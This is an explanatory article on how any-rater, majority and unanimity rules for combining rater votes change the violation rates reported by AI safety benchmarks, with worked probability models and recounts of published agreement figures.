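# Any-rater, majority and unanimity rules for declaring AI responses unsafe

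## What does it take for a response to be counted as unsafe?

To measure how often a language model gives harmful answers, developers and outside testers usually send it a large set of prompts and have raters judge each response safe or unsafe. The share of responses that count as unsafe is the violation rate. Both red-team evaluations and refusal benchmarks can produce a violation rate. In a red-team evaluation, people or programs try to make a model produce unsafe responses. A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for measuring how often a model declines or complies.

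A rater may be a person or a language model (a model judge). Raters make mistakes, and people differ about what is harmful, so evaluators often collect several judgements on each response. These judgements sometimes conflict, as when one rater objects and two do not. An evaluation with thousands of responses needs a fixed rule for deciding whether such a response counts as unsafe.

### From a response to a published rate

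*SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) uses the simplest procedure. Its 100 prompts cover serious harms such as child abuse and suicide, and three annotators labelled 3,000 model responses as safe or unsafe. All three agreed on 2,750 responses (92%), and the rest received the label chosen by two of the three. The paper reports the percentage of each model's responses that were labelled unsafe. For GPT-4 this was 1%, or one response out of 100. Three raters is a common number, and *LaMDA* (2022) also had three crowdworkers rate each response from Google's dialogue model.

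Larger benchmarks use a model to judge responses and human votes to check the model. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, that sent 43,090 prompts to each of 13 models. LlamaGuard, a language model that screens text for unsafe content, judged all 560,170 responses and marked 4.8% as unsafe. Three trained annotators then labelled 1,320 of the responses, half of which LlamaGuard had marked unsafe. All three agreed on 1,127 (85.4%), and a majority vote settled the other 193. The resulting human labels agreed with only 358 of LlamaGuard's 660 "unsafe" verdicts. The 4.8% rate comes from LlamaGuard's verdicts alone, so the human votes affect only how far readers should trust it.

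In the next version, *AILuminate* (2025), human votes affect the score even less directly. Three raters labelled each sampled response, a simple majority decided the label, and MLCommons used the labels to train model judges. A group of model judges then assesses the system under test, whose score is the percentage of its responses judged unsafe. A score of 0.1% or less earns the grade "Excellent"; the lower grades depend on the ratio to a reference system. MLCommons keeps secret how it combines the verdicts of its model judges, so that nobody can tune a model to them.

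### The k-of-n rule

Call one rater's vote that a response is unsafe a flag. Under a k-of-n rule, a response counts as unsafe if at least k of its n raters flag it. The same definition appears in voting theory under the name "uniform quota rule", for instance in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014). Three cases have familiar names:

- the any-rater rule, with k = 1, where one flag is enough;
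- the majority rule, where more than half of the raters must flag the response;
- the unanimity rule, with k = n, where all of them must.

The majority rule is the standard practice for combining annotations, according to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026). With only two raters, it is the same as the unanimity rule, since one vote out of two is not more than half.

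If the raters are interchangeable and each votes yes or no, the rule can depend only on the number of flags. If an extra flag can never turn an unsafe response into a safe one, there must be some number of flags, k, at which the label changes from safe to unsafe.

An invented example shows what the choice does. Raters A, B and C judge ten responses:

| Response | A | B | C | Flags | Any-rater | Majority | Unanimity |
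|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | flag | flag | 3 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 2 | flag | flag | – | 2 | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 3 | – | flag | flag | 2 | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 4 | flag | – | – | 1 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 5 | – | – | flag | 1 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 6 | flag | – | – | 1 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 7 | – | – | – | 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| 8 | – | – | – | 0 | safe | safe | safe |
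| 9 | – | – | – | 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| 10 | – | – | – | 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| **Violation rate** | | | | | **60%** | **30%** | **10%** |

The model, the responses and the votes are the same in all three columns. The mean flag rate, which is the share of all individual votes that are flags, doesn't depend on a rule. Here it is 10 out of 30, or 33%. It equals the average of the three violation rates, (60 + 30 + 10) / 3, because a response with one flag counts as unsafe under exactly one rule, a response with two flags under two, and a response with three flags under all three. The total number of "unsafe" labels across the rules therefore equals the total number of flags.

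The columns differ only because of responses 2 to 6, which some raters flag and others do not. When all raters agree, every k-of-n rule gives the same label. The choice of rule could change the label for 193 of 1,320 responses in the MLCommons check and 250 of 3,000 in *SimpleSafetyTests*.

### How much raters agree

Raw percentages of agreement flatter the raters. Two people who call most responses safe will often coincide even if they vote at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed share of agreement and p_e for the share to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Then

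κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raters A and B in the table agree on seven responses out of ten. A flags 40% of responses and B flags 30%, so by chance both would flag 12% and both would pass 42%. That makes p_e = 0.54 and κ = 0.16 / 0.46, about 0.35. Fleiss' kappa does the same job for more than two raters.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison between studies. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, annotators agreed 78.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.525. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a human rater and an automated pipeline agreed on only 68.6% of 105 responses, but kappa was higher, at 0.564. The rater and pipeline chose among several labels, so they were less likely to match by chance. The kappa formula implies chance agreement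 of about 28% in that study and 54% in *CAREBench*. Kappa was high in the MLCommons check (0.79 on average) and in *SimpleSafetyTests* (Fleiss' kappa of 0.83).

### The rule turns round when the outcome changes its name

Every k-of-n rule for "unsafe" is also a rule for "safe". If k flags make a response unsafe, the response is safe only when at least n − k + 1 raters call it safe. With three raters, that means all three when k = 1 and only one when k = 3. "Safe if any rater says safe" is therefore the unanimity rule for "unsafe". *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* (Christoff and Grossi, 2017) gives the formal version, a lopsided unanimity rule under which accepting a proposal takes every voter and rejecting it takes one.

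When an odd number of raters decide by majority, "safe" and "unsafe" need the same number of votes. With an even number of raters, the requirements differ by one vote. For example, if more than half of four raters must flag a response, "unsafe" takes three votes and "safe" takes two.

The name of a voting rule can mislead readers, because evaluations differ in which outcome the name refers to. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tests several rules on the votes of three model judges, including one called "optimistic any-vote", which gives a response the desirable label if any judge chooses it. For harmful requests the desirable label is "refusal", so a response counts as unsafe only if all three judges see compliance. For the harmless prompts used to test for needless refusal, the desirable label is "accept", so a response counts as refused only if all three judges say it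 was. A reader who takes "any-vote" to mean the any-rater rule would wrongly assume that one judge's vote is enough for either of these undesirable verdicts.

### Smaller choices that act like a threshold

So far each vote has been a yes or no. Raters often give more detailed judgments, which the evaluator has to convert into flags before applying any k-of-n rule. How the evaluator converts them can change whether a response counts as unsafe, just as changing k can.

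When raters score responses on a scale, whether a response is counted as unsafe can depend on which scores count as flags. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators used a scale that runs from "completely unsafe" at 0, through "somewhat unsafe" at 2 and "neutral" at 3, to "completely safe" at 5. The description of "neutral" covers both minor safety concerns and generally acceptable content, so there is a case for putting the cutoff on either side of it. If three raters give a response 2, 3 and 3, and a flag means 2 or lower, the response has one flag and passes under the majority rule. If a flag means 3 or lower, the same scores produce three flags and the response fails under every rule. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators scored harm on a ten-point scale and were instructed to put doubtful cases in a middle band,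 5 to 6, for ambiguous or borderline help. Converting such scores into a safe or unsafe label requires deciding which label the middle band gets.

It also matters whether the evaluator divides the scale into safe and unsafe before or after combining the votes. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examines four collections of online posts and comments rated on scales, including 627 tweets rated for hate speech from 1 to 5. For 63% of those tweets, no single score had more than half of the votes. The evaluator could use the most common score instead, but that is not a majority rule. If five raters give 0, 1, 2, 5 and 5 on the scale from 0 to 5, the most common score is 5, "completely safe", although three of the five put the response in the unsafe half.

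"Unsure" votes pose a similar problem. Suppose one rater flags a response and two are unsure. Christoff and Grossi define their thresholds as a share of those who vote, so if "unsure" counts as not voting, the single flag is 100% of the vote and meets even a unanimity rule. They also mention requiring an absolute number of votes instead. If that number is two, the same response counts as safe. An evaluator could also count "unsure" as a flag, on the ground that a safe response should not leave raters in doubt.

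Uncertain ratings are handled in different ways. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators labelled 185 responses and agreed on whether the response was unsafe in 182 of 183 pairs (kappa 0.963). This figure leaves out the two uncertain ratings instead of counting them as "not unsafe". The exclusion applies only to the agreement figure; the final labels came after adjudication, a further review that settles doubtful or split responses. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, two experts could mark a case as ambiguous, and a third expert decided the uncertain ones. Under the guidance in *AILuminate*, raters should lean towards "benign" for truly ambiguous content, and borderline cases that a rater cannot decide go to further review.

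Ties can occur when the number of raters is even, or when one of three judges returns no usable answer. Han and Takahashi break ties by a fixed order of priority with the largest judge model first, which in effect lets that model decide the tie. Under Christoff and Grossi's majority rule, a tie leaves the matter undecided.

Some projects discard items without enough agreement among the labellers. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had several language models label each item and kept only those with majority agreement. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) used 17 language models to label messages from Chinese group chats for suicide risk. It set a stricter threshold of two thirds of the votes and put messages that fell short into a "no consensus" pool. Discarding items is reasonable when the aim is a clean dataset, but it changes the denominator of a violation rate. If an evaluator dropped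 every split response from the table above, one of the remaining five would be unsafe, giving a rate of 20%, which none of the three rules produces.

The verdict can also depend on whether objections are counted together or separately for each hazard category. Raters for *AILuminate* judge whether a response is unacceptable under any hazard category, and need not say which. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) counts a rater's vote as unsafe if they answer "Yes" to any of a list of safety questions. In *TRIDENT* (2025), which covers finance, medicine and law, a response that meets any one unsafe criterion must be marked unsafe even if it also contains a partial refusal. These any-of-several rules determine a single rater's vote, and can be combined with a majority rule across raters. Suppose A objects to a response as hateful, B objects to it as a breach of privacy, and C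 sees nothing wrong. Two of three raters have flagged it, so the majority rule makes it unsafe. But if the evaluator takes the majority separately for each category, hate and privacy each get only one vote in three, and the response is safe. A methods section could describe either procedure as "majority vote".

### Several raters, or several responses

The any-rater, majority and unanimity rules combine several raters' judgments of a single response. Evaluators also sometimes sample many responses to one prompt and count the attack as a success if any of them is unsafe, which they can do with only one rater. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that it is misleading to compare the resulting rates with rates from a single response per prompt. An evaluation can use several raters and several responses, for example by sampling ten responses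 and giving each to three raters. The any-rater, majority or unanimity rule then determines only whether each response counts as unsafe.

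## How far can the rule alone move the reported rate?

In the table of ten invented responses, the any-rater rule gave a violation rate of 60% and the unanimity rule gave 10%. The difference of 50 points is exactly the share of split responses, five out of ten. The same holds for any set of votes. If at least one rater flags a response, then either every rater flags it or the response is split. Therefore

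any-rater rate = unanimity rate + share of split responses.

This identity holds whenever both rates come from the same votes. It requires no assumption about which responses are really unsafe, how accurate the raters are, or whether they vote independently. Every other k-of-n rule gives a rate between the any-rater and unanimity rates, because raising k by one removes only the responses with exactly k flags from the unsafe group. The share of split responses is therefore the largest change that any choice of k could make.

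A reader can apply the identity whenever an evaluation reports how often its raters were unanimous. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used five model judges to decide whether responses were harmful, and all five agreed on 65.8% of them. The judges split on the other 34.2%, so the any-rater rule would give a rate 34.2 percentage points higher than the unanimity rule. The majority rate falls between the two, but these figures don't show where, because a four-to-one split could mean that four judges called the response harmful or that only one did.

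Differences in strictness between raters are enough to create a gap between the any-rater and unanimity rates. The any-rater rate cannot be lower than the strictest rater's flag rate, and the unanimity rate cannot be higher than the most lenient rater's. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. The two most lenient call 30% abnormal and the strictest calls 60% abnormal. An any-rater rule would label at least 60% of these traces abnormal and a unanimity rule at most 30%, whichever traces the five disagree about.

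### The same flag probability for every response

Predicting the size of the gap takes a model of how raters vote. In the simplest one, a rater flags any response with the same probability p, and the raters vote independently. All n raters then flag a response with probability p^n, and none of them does with probability (1 − p)^n. This gives

- any-rater rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n
- unanimity rate = p^n
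- k-of-n rate = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j raters out of n. For the majority rule, the sum starts at the first whole number above n/2. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, use the same sum for a different kind of vote, in which a language model attempts a problem several times and the most common answer wins. They break ties at random, which adds half the probability of a tie. Under the majority rule as defined here, a tie counts as safe.

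A flag probability (p) of about 1/3 is realistic for conversations in which people try to provoke a chatbot. Aroyo and colleagues found that 33% of ratings in the smaller of the two DICES datasets were "unsafe". With three raters and p = 1/3, the model predicts that out of 27 responses, on average 8 will get no flags, 12 will get one, 6 will get two and 1 will get three. The any-rater rate is therefore 19/27 (70.4%), the majority rate is 7/27 (25.9%) and the unanimity rate is 1/27 (3.7%). The any-rater rate is 19 times the unanimity rate.

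When flags are rare, the gap between the rules is smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. With three raters and p = 5%, the any-rater rate is 14.3%, the majority rate 0.7% and the unanimity rate about 0.01%. For small p, the any-rater rate is close to 3p and the majority rate is close to 3p², so a developer who halves p roughly halves the any-rater rate and cuts the majority rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

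The model also treats the raters as interchangeable, which Vanbelle and colleagues say is often inappropriate when each rater has their own style. Suppose three independent raters flag 10%, 30% and 60% of responses. Their average is still one third, but the any-rater rate rises from 70.4% to 74.8% and the unanimity rate falls from 3.7% to 1.8%. So if votes are independent, differences between raters widen the gap between the two rates. Differences between responses narrow it, and their effect is usually much larger.

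### Why the gap narrows when responses differ

Raters are more likely to flag a working recipe for a poison than a polite refusal. Suppose that they never flag 40% of responses and flag each of the others with probability 5/9. The mean flag rate is again one third (0.6 × 5/9). With three raters, the any-rater rate is now 54.7%, the majority rate 35.0% and the unanimity rate 10.3%. The any-rater rate has fallen because 40% of responses never receive a flag. The unanimity rate has risen because the flags are concentrated on fewer responses, so they coincide more often.

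In the extreme case, all raters flag the same third of the responses and no others. They agree on every response, so all three rules give an unsafe rate of 33.3%.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the general result for repeated attempts at a problem, where success means that at least one attempt is correct. This has the same form as the any-rater rule, with attempts in place of raters and correct answers in place of flags. The curve (1 − p)^n bends upwards for n of two or more, so its average over varying values of p is higher than its value at the average p. More responses therefore go unflagged than the simple model predicts. The curve p^n also bends upwards, so the unanimity rate is higher than the model predicts. The majority rate can be higher or lower, depending on how p varies.

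A common way to let p vary smoothly is to draw it for each response from a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β). If α = 2/3 and β = 4/3, the mean is one third. About 26% of responses then have a flag probability below 10%, and about 3% have one above 90%. The number of flags follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly j flags is

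C(n, j) × B(α + j, β + n − j) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function.

The calculation for three raters is easier one vote at a time. The chance that the first rater flags the response is α/(α + β) = 1/3. Each flag is evidence that p is high for this response, and it adds 1 to α. The chance that the second rater also flags it is then (5/3)/3 = 5/9, and after two flags, the chance of a third is (8/3)/4 = 2/3. All three raters flag the response with probability 1/3 × 5/9 × 2/3 = 10/81, or 12.3%.

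Each "safe" vote likewise adds 1 to β, so the chance that nobody flags a response is 2/3 × 7/9 × 5/6 = 35/81. The any-rater rate is the remaining 46/81, or 56.8%. The chance that exactly two raters flag it is 15/81, and adding the 10/81 chance that all three do gives a majority rate of 25/81, or 30.9%.

The gap between the any-rater and unanimity rates has shrunk from 66.7 to 44.4 points. How far it shrinks depends on ρ, the correlation between two raters' votes on the same response. ρ ranges from 0, when p is the same for every response, to 1, when every p is either 0 or 1. It equals the variance of p divided by m(1 − m), where m is the mean flag rate. For a beta distribution, ρ is 1/(α + β + 1), which is 1/3 here.

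With three raters, a response with flag probability p is split with probability 3p(1 − p). Averaging this over all responses gives

share of split responses = 3m(1 − m)(1 − ρ),

whatever the shape of the distribution. The next table keeps the mean flag rate at one third and changes only ρ, using beta distributions between the two extremes.

| Correlation ρ | Any-rater | Majority | Unanimity | Split responses |
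|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | 25.9% | 3.7% | 66.7% |
| 1/3 | 56.8% | 30.9% | 12.3% | 44.4% |
| 0.6 | 47.0% | 32.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| 0.8 | 40.1% | 33.2% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

Votes from a panel of language models suggest that the correlation matters a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The task is unrelated to safety, but each verdict was either right or wrong, so a wrong verdict can stand in for a flag. The models were wrong 32.5% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, at least one model would have been wrong on 97% of the pairs, and all nine would almost never have been wrong together. Instead, at least one was wrong on 71.0% of the pairs, and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. A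 beta distribution with the same mean and the correlation that Kohli measured (0.391) predicts 71.2% and 4.7%.

This close fit does not explain why the votes are correlated. Some items may be harder than others, but when Kohli grouped the pairs by how much human annotators disagreed about them, this measure of difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. Models with similar training may also share blind spots. The cause matters for deciding which rule makes fewer errors, but it does not affect the reported rate, because each rule uses only the number of flags on each response.

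### What changes when an evaluator adds raters

The number of raters changes the violation rate even when the rule keeps the same name. The next table uses the beta distribution with parameters 2/3 and 4/3 throughout and assumes that any added raters come from the same pool as the original ones.

| Raters | Any-rater | Majority | Unanimity | Mean flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
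| 3 | 56.8% | 30.9% | 12.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 29.9% | 7.0% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 76.1% | 29.1% | 3.5% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 77.6% | 25.2% | 3.1% | 33.3% |
| Limit | 100% | 27.8% | 0% | 33.3% |

An extra rater can add a first flag to a response but cannot remove one, so the any-rater rate can only rise. With the beta distribution used here, it rises slowly. Bay and Yearick's formula implies that each further halving of the share of responses without any flag requires multiplying the total number of raters by about 2.8. If every response instead had a flag probability of one third, that share would halve with every 1.7 extra raters. Aroyo and colleagues kept 104 raters for each conversation in their smaller dataset after removing careless ones. With that many raters, the any-rater rate under the beta distribution would be 95%. If there are responses that no rater would ever flag, the rate levels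 off below 100%.

The unanimity rate falls as raters are added, because one "safe" vote overrides any number of flags. It approaches the share of responses that every possible rater would flag, which is zero under this distribution.

As the panel grows, the share of raters who flag a response approaches that response's p. The majority rate therefore approaches the share of responses with p above one half, which is 27.8% here. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) derives the same kind of limit with a general cutoff in place of one half. For example, if the rule required more than two thirds of the raters to flag a response, the rate would approach 15.4%.

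The drop at ten raters comes from ties. For 7.7% of responses, exactly five of the ten raters flag the response as unsafe, and the majority rule counts these responses as safe. The effect is larger in small panels. The majority rate is 30.9% with three raters, 22.2% with four and 29.9% with five. Counting ties among four raters as unsafe would raise the rate from 22.2% to 39.5%.

A rule that requires a fixed number of flags also becomes less strict as the panel grows. Requiring two flags to declare a response unsafe is the majority rule for three raters and gives a rate of 30.9%. The same requirement gives 45.9% with five raters and 63.1% with ten, and the ten-rater figure is closer to the any-rater rate than to the majority rate.

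These limits depend on the whole distribution of p, which is hard to estimate from a small panel. In the earlier example, where raters never flag 40% of responses and flag the rest with probability 5/9, the mean flag rate and the correlation are the same as in the beta example. With three raters, the majority rates differ by only four points (35.0% in the earlier example and 30.9% in the beta example). With very large panels they differ by more than thirty points, because a majority flags nearly all of the 60% of responses with p = 5/9. An evaluator who has only three ratings per response therefore cannot safely predict what a majority of a hundred would decide. Researchers with many ratings per item can estimate what smaller panels would decide, and Aroyo and colleagues point out that smaller panels can be drawn from their dataset to see how results vary at the usual sizes of three to five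 raters.

The mean flag rate stays at 33.3% for any number of raters, apart from sampling error, and extra raters reduce that error only slightly. Bay and Yearick use a standard formula from survey sampling, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), to convert n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent votes. With a correlation of ρ = 1/3, three raters are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes and ten to 2.5, and no panel can exceed 3. For 1,000 responses, going from three raters to ten lowers the standard error of the mean flag rate from 1.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Collecting more responses is usually a better way to make the mean more precise than adding raters.

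That advice does not extend to every use of ratings. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, also simulate ratings in two stages, first drawing a distribution for each item and then drawing ratings from it. They tested whether one model matches human ratings better than another, and found that for many common measures even five to ten ratings per item were too few. Their simulation ignores who gave each rating, but real raters carry their habits from one item to the next. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of raters per item for one toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20.

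### Reading a rate published without n and k

Suppose an evaluation reports a violation rate of 30% but does not say how many raters judged each response or how many flags were needed. If the reader assumes three independent raters and the same flag probability p for every response, the mean flag rate would be 11% under the any-rater rule, 36% under the majority rule and 67% under the unanimity rule. With ten raters, it would range from 3.5% under the any-rater rule to 89% under the unanimity rule. The reader therefore cannot tell from the reported rate how often a typical rater objects to a response.

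Whatever the rule was, at least 30% of responses received a flag, so the any-rater rate on the same votes is 30% or more and the unanimity rate is 30% or less. If the evaluation also reports the share of split responses, a different choice of k could not have moved the rate by more than that share. Under the any-rater rule, a reported rate of 0% means that nobody flagged any response, but under the unanimity rule with three raters, two of them could have flagged every response.

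Knowing n and k narrows the range of possible flag rates but doesn't determine the exact rate. If the 30% is a majority rate from three raters, the mean flag rate could be as low as 20%, with two flags on each response declared unsafe and none elsewhere, or as high as 53%, with three flags on each response declared unsafe and one on every other. The any-rater rate would be 30% in the first case and 100% in the second.

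For three raters, two more figures close the gap: the mean flag rate m and Fleiss' kappa. A split response has two disagreeing pairs of raters out of three, so the share of split responses is 1.5 times the average disagreement between pairs. For Fleiss' kappa, as Vanbelle and colleagues explain, the disagreement to expect by chance is 2m(1 − m). Combining the two gives the earlier formula with kappa in place of ρ:

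S = 3m(1 − m)(1 − κ),

where S is the share of split responses. The three violation rates also add up to 3m. If V is the majority rate, it follows that

any-rater rate = (3m − V + S) / 2
unanimity rate = (3m − V − S) / 2.

With m = 1/3, κ = 1/3 and V = 30.9%, these formulas give the same 56.8% and 12.3% as the beta example, although they do not assume a beta distribution. They apply only if every rater judged every response and all the figures come from the same set of responses, so an agreement figure from a small validation sample cannot replace the kappa of the full evaluation.

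With more than three raters, kappa no longer determines the share of split responses. Among five raters, a single dissenter produces four disagreeing pairs out of ten, while a three-to-two vote produces six. The same average disagreement can come from many mildly split responses or fewer evenly split ones. Calculating the rate for every k requires the number of responses with no flags, one flag, and so on up to n.

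## What happens when real safety ratings are counted under different rules?

Evaluations rarely publish the number of responses at each flag count (none, one, two and so on), so readers usually can't look up the unsafe rate under another rule. Many do publish agreement figures, which readers can often use to estimate the missing rates to within a few percentage points. In the datasets below, the any-rater rate exceeds the unanimity rate by about 7 percentage points at the low end and an estimated 55 at the high end.

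### Conversations with more than a hundred raters

DICES has far more ratings per item than most safety datasets. In its conversations, people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into an unsafe answer over at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply. The smaller of the two datasets has 350 conversations, and 123 raters in the United States judged every one. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters whose work looked careless, for example because they were suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The other 104 produced 36,400 ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Counting "unsure" as a flag would raise the mean flag rate from 33% to 39%.

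Google's own trust and safety experts also labelled each conversation. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, set these labels against the majority vote of the 104 raters:

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Crowd majority: safe** | 46% | 30% |
| **Crowd majority: unsafe** | 4% | 20% |

The majority rule gives a violation rate of 24%, less than half the experts' 50%. The crowd majority and the experts disagree on 34% of conversations, nearly always because the experts objected and most of the crowd did not. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately drew about half of the conversations from those already labelled unsafe, so the experts' 50% is not an estimate of how often the chatbot gave unsafe responses.

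The experts cited bias about inherited attributes, such as race, in 24.6% of conversations, while the crowd cited it in 11.6%. In one conversation a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts called this unsafe, while 70 of the 104 raters called it safe. In another, the experts objected to friendly talk about Fourth of July fireworks because fireworks are regulated goods. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret the gap as a difference in expertise. The experts know company policies that crowd workers may never see, and crowd workers may recognise harms that a small group of experts overlooks.

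No published recount of DICES appears to give the any-rater or unanimity rate for the whole panel. The nearest thing is a simulation by Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*, who needed a reference label for each conversation and tried two low thresholds. They used 120 raters per conversation instead of 104, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the majority rate, but the differences are far too large for that to matter much:

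| What makes a conversation unsafe | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| At least 10% of 120 raters flag it | 92% |
| At least 15% of 120 raters flag it | 80% |
| At least one of five randomly chosen raters flags it | 76% |
| A majority of 104 raters flags it | 24% |

If an objection from any one of the 120 raters were enough, at least 92% of the conversations would be declared unsafe. More than half of the conversations were rated unsafe by at least 15% of raters but not by a majority. Some threshold between those two would give a rate close to the experts' 50%, though not necessarily by picking the same conversations.

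The 76% for five raters is the most useful figure for judging ordinary evaluations, which seldom use more than five. The beta example in the previous section had nearly the same mean flag rate and a correlation of one third, but gave only 66.7%, so the DICES votes seem to be less correlated than that. A beta distribution with a mean of 33% and a correlation of one sixth matches the observed 76% for five raters and 80% for the 15% threshold. It comes fairly close on the other two figures, giving 89% instead of the observed 92% and 20% instead of the observed 24%. For a panel of three, the same distribution gives an any-rater rate of 63%, a majority rate of 28% and a unanimity rate of 8%. These are estimates from a fitted curve, but the individual ratings are public, so an actual recount would be easy.

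For the full panel, the any-rater and unanimity rates would be poor measures of the chatbot's safety. A single rater who marks everything unsafe raises the any-rater rate to 100%, and one who marks everything safe lowers the unanimity rate to zero. Removing such raters, as Aroyo and colleagues did, hardly affects the majority result on a panel of a hundred, but it can determine the result under the other two rules.

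Most of the disagreement does not come from careless raters, however. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) randomly split 112 of the raters into two halves, whose average ratings correlated at 0.95 across the conversations. Two large panels would thus rank the conversations almost identically, even though the members of each panel disagree among themselves. Small panels are much less dependable. The average of three random raters correlated at 0.72 with the average of the whole pool, and the median single rater's ratings correlated with it at 0.51. Three raters can give a reasonable estimate of the mean flag rate and still flag different conversations than another three would.

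### A test on which raters mostly agree

The annotators in *SimpleSafetyTests* disagreed on only 250 of 3,000 responses, so the any-rater and unanimity rates differ by 8.3 percentage points. The majority rule counts 608 responses (20.3%) as unsafe.

Each split response could have had one or two unsafe votes, so the counts alone allow an any-rater rate anywhere from 20.3% to 28.6%. The reported kappa of 0.83 narrows this range because, with three raters, kappa and the share of split responses together determine the mean flag rate, which is about 20.6%. The formulas at the end of the previous section then give an any-rater rate of about 25% and a unanimity rate of about 17%. Because the paper rounds kappa to two decimals, each of these rates could be off by a little more than a percentage point.

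The any-rater rate alone gives a roughly accurate picture of these models, but raters disagreed on about a third of the responses that at least one of them flagged as unsafe. Much of the 92% overall agreement comes from the many responses that were plainly safe, such as flat refusals.

### Biased answers to medical questions

In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) count the same votes under both an any-rater and a majority rule, which few others do. They examined whether answers from Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model for medicine, contained bias that could worsen health inequalities. Three physicians and three health equity experts rated each answer to 240 questions, 100 of which came from a set designed to provoke biased answers. Raters flagged an answer if they saw minor or severe bias, which is a narrower judgment than "unsafe"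 but can be counted under the same rules.

Compared with the mean flag rate, the any-rater rule raised the rate of bias and widened the differences between rater groups, while the majority rule lowered the rate and narrowed the differences. Pfohl and colleagues show the rates in a chart, but readers can closely approximate them from the printed agreement figures.

The physicians flagged bias in 7.8% of their votes. Their Randolph's kappa, a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no question, was 0.738, so two physicians disagreed about 13.1% of the time. With three raters, the share of split answers is 1.5 times that, or 19.7%. As in the previous section, the rates under the three rules add up to three times the mean flag rate, here 23.4%. Since the unanimity rate cannot be higher than the majority rate, the any-rater rate is between 20% and 21% and the majority rate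 is between 1% and 4%.

The health equity experts had a mean flag rate of 22.0% and split on 45.4% of answers. Their any-rater rate must therefore be between 45% and 52%, and their majority rate between 7% and 21%. So the any-rater rule counts at least five times as many answers as biased as the majority rule does for physicians, and at least twice as many for equity experts.

Pfohl and colleagues also recruited members of the public ("consumers"), and for 238 of the questions they list how the majority in each group answered:

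| Group | Share of votes reporting bias | Answers that the majority rated as biased |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 4 of 238 (1.7%) |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 19 of 238 (8.0%) |
| Consumers | 43% | 50 of 238 (21.0%) |

In all three groups, most of the individual objections disappear under majority rule. Some may disappear because the raters chose among no bias, minor bias and significant bias. If two raters see bias but disagree about how serious it is, neither grade has a majority.

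### Ten raters on borderline cases

The validation of *BabelSafe* used larger panels. For each of 13 language settings, ten people judged 20 seed queries (simple requests built directly from a safety rule), 20 queries that were more elaborate, 20 with an adversarial suffix, and 20 model responses. The raters saw the relevant rule and decided whether the item broke it. The validation compared their judgments with the dataset's own label, which required at least four of five language models to agree.

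Individual raters matched the label 88.1% of the time on seed queries but only 72.6% on the model responses, which the researchers had designed to fall close to a rule's boundary. The majority vote of the ten raters matched the label on 82.7% of responses. Five-to-five ties counted as failures to match, so the other 17.3% consists of ties and majorities that contradicted the label.

The paper reports agreement with the label, not the violation rate under each rule, but its figures imply a minimum gap between the any-rater and unanimity rates. If every majority had been unanimous, individual votes would have matched the label as often as majorities did, apart from ties, but they matched it 10.1 points less often. The shortfall must come from dissenters on panels whose majority matched the label, and a panel of ten can have at most four of them. At least a quarter of the responses were therefore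 split, so the any-rater and unanimity rates differ by at least 25 points. The true gap is probably much larger, because the minimum assumes that all the panels that went against the label did so unanimously.

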